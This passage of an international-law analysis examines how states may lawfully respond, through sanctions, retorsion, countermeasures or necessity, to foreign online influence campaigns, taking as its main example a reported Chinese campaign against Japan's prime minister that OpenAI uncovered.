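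The European Union adopted its legal framework for such sanctions, which targets "Russia's destabilising activities", on 8 October 2024. It covers people and organisations that carry out, support or benefit from Russian government actions that threaten democracy, stability or security in the Union, including co-ordinated information manipulation. The Union can freeze their assets, ban them from entering and forbid Europeans to give them money. It sanctioned the first 16 people and three organisations on 16 December 2024. A year later, three days after Germany's statement, it added 12 people and two organisations, including John Mark Dougan, a former American deputy sheriff living in Moscow, whom it linked to Storm-1516.

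These criteria require a connection to the Russian government's actions or policies, a looser test than those in Articles 4 to 11. Someone who merely benefits from a policy can go on the list. The Union also does not have to find that the policy breached international law.

The United States and Britain have both sanctioned the Social Design Agency and Structura, two Russian companies behind Doppelganger. The American Treasury did so in March 2024, and described their work as part of a "foreign malign influence campaign" for the Russian government. Britain followed on 28 October 2024, and also sanctioned a third organisation and three senior figures. On 9 December 2025 it sanctioned Rybar, the media brand whose users OpenAI later banned. The British government said that Russia's presidential administration partly co-ordinated Rybar and that the state corporation Rostec helped to fund it.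 If that is right, Rybar has a closer tie to the state than any OpenAI reported. But partial co-ordination and funding do not amount to effective control over a particular set of posts.

The American sanctions of 31 December 2024 came much closer to the language of Article 8. They targeted the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that Western governments connect with Storm-1516. The Treasury said the organisation had worked at the direction of, and with funding from, Russian military intelligence, the GRU. It also said the organisation had used generative AI to produce disinformation about the 2024 American election, and had built its own server for the AI tools so that foreign hosting companies could not block them. This allegation of direction is about as strong as a claimant could want, but the Treasury published few of the facts behind it.

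In these announcements, governments identified culprits and described harm, but none based its measures on the breach of a named rule of international law. The American expulsions of 2016 were similar. President Obama accused Russia of undermining "established international norms of behavior", and such norms may or may not be legally binding.

A government has good reasons to stop at retorsion. It can use retorsion without making a legal claim, and a claim would commit it to a position on coercion or sovereignty that others could use against its own intelligence services. Reliance on retorsion is therefore weak evidence that states regard covert influence as unlawful. It isn't evidence that they regard it as lawful either, since a government can keep quiet about a legal claim it believes it has.

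### The conditions for countermeasures

Countermeasures allow the targeted state to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Suppose a foreign intelligence service sent the false voting messages described in the previous section, and the targeted state wants to suspend an agreement that gives the other country's airlines landing rights. Because it has no general right to do this, it must meet the conditions the International Law Commission set out in Articles 49 to 54.

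The other state must be responsible for a wrongful act, and the responding state must be the one that suffered it. The response must aim to make the responsible state meet its obligations to stop the wrong and make reparation for it, not to punish that state. This limit matters for influence campaigns because they are often over before anyone identifies them. The victim of the voting messages could still suspend the landing rights after the election if the other state refused to make reparation.

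Under Article 52, the injured state must first call on the other state to comply. It must then give notice of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice if it must act urgently to preserve its rights. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that his government did not accept a duty to give notice in every case, because notice could expose secret capabilities.

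The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tallinn Workshops on International Law and Cyber Operations* (2023) describes a February 2022 workshop at which officials and experts still disagreed about whether a state must give warning before taking countermeasures. It does not name the speakers. One complaint was that a warned state can prepare, which may make an online countermeasure useless. One participant thought that the law requires only a call to stop the wrongful conduct. But someone also asked how a state would know that it was the target of a covert countermeasure. That objection is hard to answer, because a countermeasure cannot induce a state to comply if the state mistakes it for a technical fault.

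The response must also be proportionate. Article 51 requires it to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", and the Commission includes the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake in the comparison. The response does not have to be the same kind of act as the wrong. In a 1978 arbitration about air traffic, France had stopped an American airline from changing to a smaller aircraft in London on the way to Paris, and the United States responded by ordering a halt to some French flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators compared the importance of the principle at stake as well as the money lost, and did not find the American response clearly disproportionate. In the Danube case, Hungary had wrongly abandoned a joint project of dams and canals, but the ICJ held that Czechoslovakia's response of taking most of the river's water was disproportionate.

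As far as possible, the state must choose a measure that it can undo, such as suspending landing rights rather than destroying the only copy of a database.

Article 50 prohibits countermeasures that involve the threat or use of force, violate fundamental human rights or breach other rules from which no state may depart. The injured state must also keep respecting the inviolability of diplomats, embassies and their archives, so it may expel an ambassador but not detain one. It must end its countermeasures once the other state has complied. It must suspend them if the wrong has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, unless the other state is not co-operating with the court in good faith.

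A state can also take countermeasures in response to a breach of due diligence. Several participants in the Estonian workshops distinguished states that are unwilling to act from those that are unable to. A government that wants to shut down a troll farm but lacks the means has not breached the duty, so it is not a lawful target for countermeasures.

### Blaming the wrong state

A state that takes countermeasures acts at its own risk. If the accused state was not responsible, suspending its landing rights breaches an agreement, and the state that suspended them owes reparation. A reasonable mistake does not excuse the breach, according to the International cyber law: interactive toolkit's *Scenario 05*, a worked example about a hacking campaign. The Commission's commentary also puts the risk of legal error on the state taking countermeasures, so a government that correctly identifies who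 ran a campaign is still liable if the campaign was not unlawful.

In the toolkit's scenario, an attack knocks out companies in state A for several days, and a group with state B's name in its title claims responsibility. B won't help with the investigation, so A's police break into computers in B. They find that some of the activity came from the network of B's armed forces, and identify two military officers. According to the toolkit, the break-in could qualify as a countermeasure if B was responsible for the attacks, but might be a wrongful act by A if B was not. A therefore can't tell whether it was entitled to break in until it has done so. Another problem is that Article 49 allows countermeasures to induce compliance, not to collect evidence.

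A state that relies on a company's report bears the risk that the report is wrong. Suppose Japan suspended landing rights because OpenAI had linked the ChatGPT user to Chinese law enforcement, and the user turned out to be a freelance writer who had a police client and had invented details. Japan would owe China reparation, and OpenAI's usual care would not be a defense. OpenAI would owe China nothing under international law. A report that relies on the word "associated" for its central link is therefore a poor basis for a countermeasure, though it can be a good reason to start an investigation.

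Retorsion carries much less legal risk than countermeasures if the attribution is wrong. A government that expels a diplomat over a campaign someone else ran has acted unfairly and may have damaged a relationship for nothing, but it has broken no rule. Sanctions on named people fall somewhere between the two, because those people can challenge them in court. EU courts annul listings that lack a solid factual basis, and a company report that gives no reasons for its most important finding might not provide one.

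### Help from other states

A small country that suspends its trade commitments to a large one may hurt mainly itself, so it will want other states to help. They can always join in with retorsion, as the European Union's members do when they adopt sanctions together. Whether they may also take countermeasures on the victim's behalf is disputed.

Article 54 of the Articles on State Responsibility leaves open whether states that are not directly injured may take countermeasures to support the one that is. It preserves the right of certain other states to take "lawful measures", but does not specify whether a measure that breaks an obligation can be lawful. Estonia's president argued in 2019 that such countermeasures are allowed, and France rejected the idea the same year. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was open to the idea. In 2022, Canada found too little state practice to conclude that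 the law allows it.

At the Estonian workshop, some participants saw practice moving towards collective countermeasures and thought a joint response would be more effective. Another replied that a state that is not a victim would be committing a wrongful act by taking countermeasures. Others asked whether every state that joined in would become a party to the dispute, which would be unlikely to calm it.

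Article 54 covers only states entitled to complain under Article 48, which requires the breach of an obligation owed to a group of states or to the international community as a whole. States usually treat intervention in an election as a wrong to the state holding it. A claim based on self-determination is more doubtful on the merits, but it would give other states a better argument that they are entitled to complain, because the ICJ has described self-determination as a right that all states have an interest in protecting.

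The workshop discussed a more modest solution, in which other states help the victim without breaking any obligation of their own. An ally could share intelligence, lend investigators or help secure an election commission's network, none of which has to be justified as a countermeasure. But if the ally disables a server in the responsible state, it needs a justification for its own conduct.

### Necessity and self-defence

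The plea of necessity, in Article 25, is attractive because it does not depend on who is to blame. A state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. In doing so, the state must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. It cannot plead necessity if it helped to cause the situation.

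Germany accepted in its 2021 position paper that necessity can sometimes justify an online operation when the conditions for countermeasures are not met. The expert panel that did the preparatory work for Japan's 2025 law on active cyber defence thought necessity would be easier to invoke in practice than countermeasures. That seems right when an unidentified attacker targets a hospital or a power station.

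Influence campaigns rarely justify a plea of necessity, which excuses an otherwise unlawful act only if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In the Danube case, Hungary argued that it had abandoned the dams to prevent an ecological disaster. The ICJ accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but found the danger too uncertain and too distant, and thought Hungary had other ways to deal with it. A government facing false voting messages on election day can argue that the danger is grave and immediate. But if it could correct the messages on television, disabling a server in another country is not the only way to protect the vote. A government responding to cartoons about a prime minister cannot show a grave peril.

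Self-defence is even harder to justify. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter allows it only against an armed attack, and in *Nicaragua* the ICJ reserved that term for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. Posts do not meet that threshold because they do not kill people or destroy buildings. If a state used posts to help organise an invasion, the invasion would be the armed attack.

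### What Japan could do about the Takaichi campaign

Japan's options after OpenAI's February 2026 report depend on what Japan could prove. The published evidence supports only the first column of the table. The last column assumes facts that Japan does not have, or a broader reading of the law than most states accept.

| Response | Attribution unproved | Attribution proved, but no breach | Both proved |
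|---|---|---|---|
| Publish findings, ask platforms to act | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Prosecute individuals | Lawful, with enough evidence of a crime | Lawful, but officials may claim immunity | Lawful, but officials may claim immunity |
| Expel diplomats, refuse visas | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Freeze assets | Lawful if no treaty protects them | Lawful if no treaty protects them | Lawful, even against a treaty if the conditions for countermeasures are met |
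| Suspend landing rights | At Japan's own risk | Unlawful | Lawful if the conditions for countermeasures are met |
| Covert campaign of persuasion | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful, unless persuasion itself was the breach |

If attribution stays unproved, Japan can still respond in most of the ways governments do in practice. It can say that it takes the report seriously, ask China for an explanation, send the account details and request an investigation. It can also expel an official from the Chinese embassy, though it might want more evidence than a chatbot account before doing so. Suspending landing rights would be risky. On the European view described earlier, the suspension would be lawful if China turned out to be responsible for a wrongful act, which Japan could not know in advance.

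Suppose a staff list and the original status reports prove that a provincial police unit ran the campaign, but the memes breached no obligation. This is the most likely result if Japan ever obtains the evidence. Japan could then accuse China by name and allies would find it easier to join in, which would be a major political change. But the law would permit hardly any new responses, and countermeasures would still be unlawful.

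For the last column, suppose the unit had also sent the planned emails, and they wrecked a consultation on immigration badly enough to violate Japan's sovereignty. Japan could then demand that China stop and make reparation. If China refused, Japan could suspend some landing rights until China complied, after giving notice and offering talks. The suspension would have to be small, because the injury was one spoiled consultation. Japan could not take China to the ICJ without China's consent, because China does not accept the court's general jurisdiction.

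The Security Council would be little better, because China is a permanent member. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but, as the Estonian workshop noted, a permanent member can still veto sanctions or the use of force.

Japan could also consider responding in kind, with fake accounts that mock China's leaders. Former American officials told journalists in 2024 that the CIA had begun a similar covert campaign against the Chinese government in 2019. If memes about Takaichi do not breach international law, neither do memes about Xi Jinping. Japan would then need no more justification than for any other unfriendly act, and would not have to prove that China had targeted it first.

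But if Japan accused China of a breach by taking the broader view that deceiving a foreign public is coercive in itself, its own fake accounts would be unlawful too, unless they qualified as a countermeasure. They would be poorly suited to that, because Japan could not make a demand through secret posts, giving notice would expose the accounts, and Japan could delete the posts but could not undo their effect on what readers believed. A campaign that impersonated Chinese police or gave false orders to officials would face the same obstacles even if Japan did not consider deception coercive in itself. Japan could avoid all of these obstacles by campaigning openly in its own name.

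### What Japan has done

Japan's public response has been political and domestic. On 27 February 2026, soon after OpenAI published its findings, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said that the "situation threatens the very foundations of democracy". Takaichi's office called suspicious foreign accounts that had posted about the February election a "national security threat" and said that "countermeasures must be urgently prioritized". In context, "countermeasures" has its everyday meaning rather than its legal one. The statement did not name a state or allege a breach. Reuters reported it alongside an American research institute's finding of 35 accounts on X that attacked Takaichi. China's embassy in Washington called the institute's analysis "groundless".

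Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi was even more guarded. In March, a journalist asked him about an analysis by the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun and the company Sakana AI, which had found that China probably began an online campaign six days after Takaichi's remarks in parliament about Taiwan. *Press Conference by Foreign Minister MOTEGI Toshimitsu* (2026), a transcript from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that he called the work thorough but declined to assess individual surveys. He referred to "various actors" and talked about improving the ministry's own analysis. No Japanese protest to China, sanction or legal claim over the ChatGPT case has become public.

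Japan's government has focused on institutions and criminal law. In May 2026 parliament passed an act creating a National Intelligence Council, which will deal with influence operations by foreign spies, among other matters, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Establish National Intelligence Council*. Prime Minister Takaichi called the act a "first step" in remarks the Prime Minister's Office of Japan published as *Prime Minister Takaichi spoke to the press*.

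The next step may be a register of foreign agents. Jiji Press' *Japan Mulling Registration System for Foreign Agents* (2026) reports that the government hopes to submit a bill as early as spring 2027. The National Police Agency put its proposals to an expert panel on 20 November, and 日本時事新聞's *外国代理人の届出制度、警察庁が要件案* (2026) sets them out. People would have to register if they met three conditions together:

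- they have taken on an activity under an arrangement with a foreign government or similar body, or on its instructions or at its request
- they aim to benefit that body by influencing Japanese elections or policy
- they contact public officials, spread information or provide money or other benefits

The agency also suggested punishing foreign agents, whether or not they had registered, for deception (such as giving a false identity) or intimidation that the criminal code does not already cover. It asked the panel whether to include foreign local governments and groups controlled by a foreign government, and how to avoid discouraging legitimate activity. Panel members had already called for protecting genuine journalism and research.

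A foreign-agent registration law would avoid several problems that a claim against China would face. If the law covers local governments, a request from a provincial police unit could be enough to require a Japanese influencer to register, even though the same request might not make the influencer's posts China's conduct under Article 8. Prosecutors would not have to prove coercion or a violation of sovereignty. But they would still need a defendant they could bring to court, and the ChatGPT user was probably in China.
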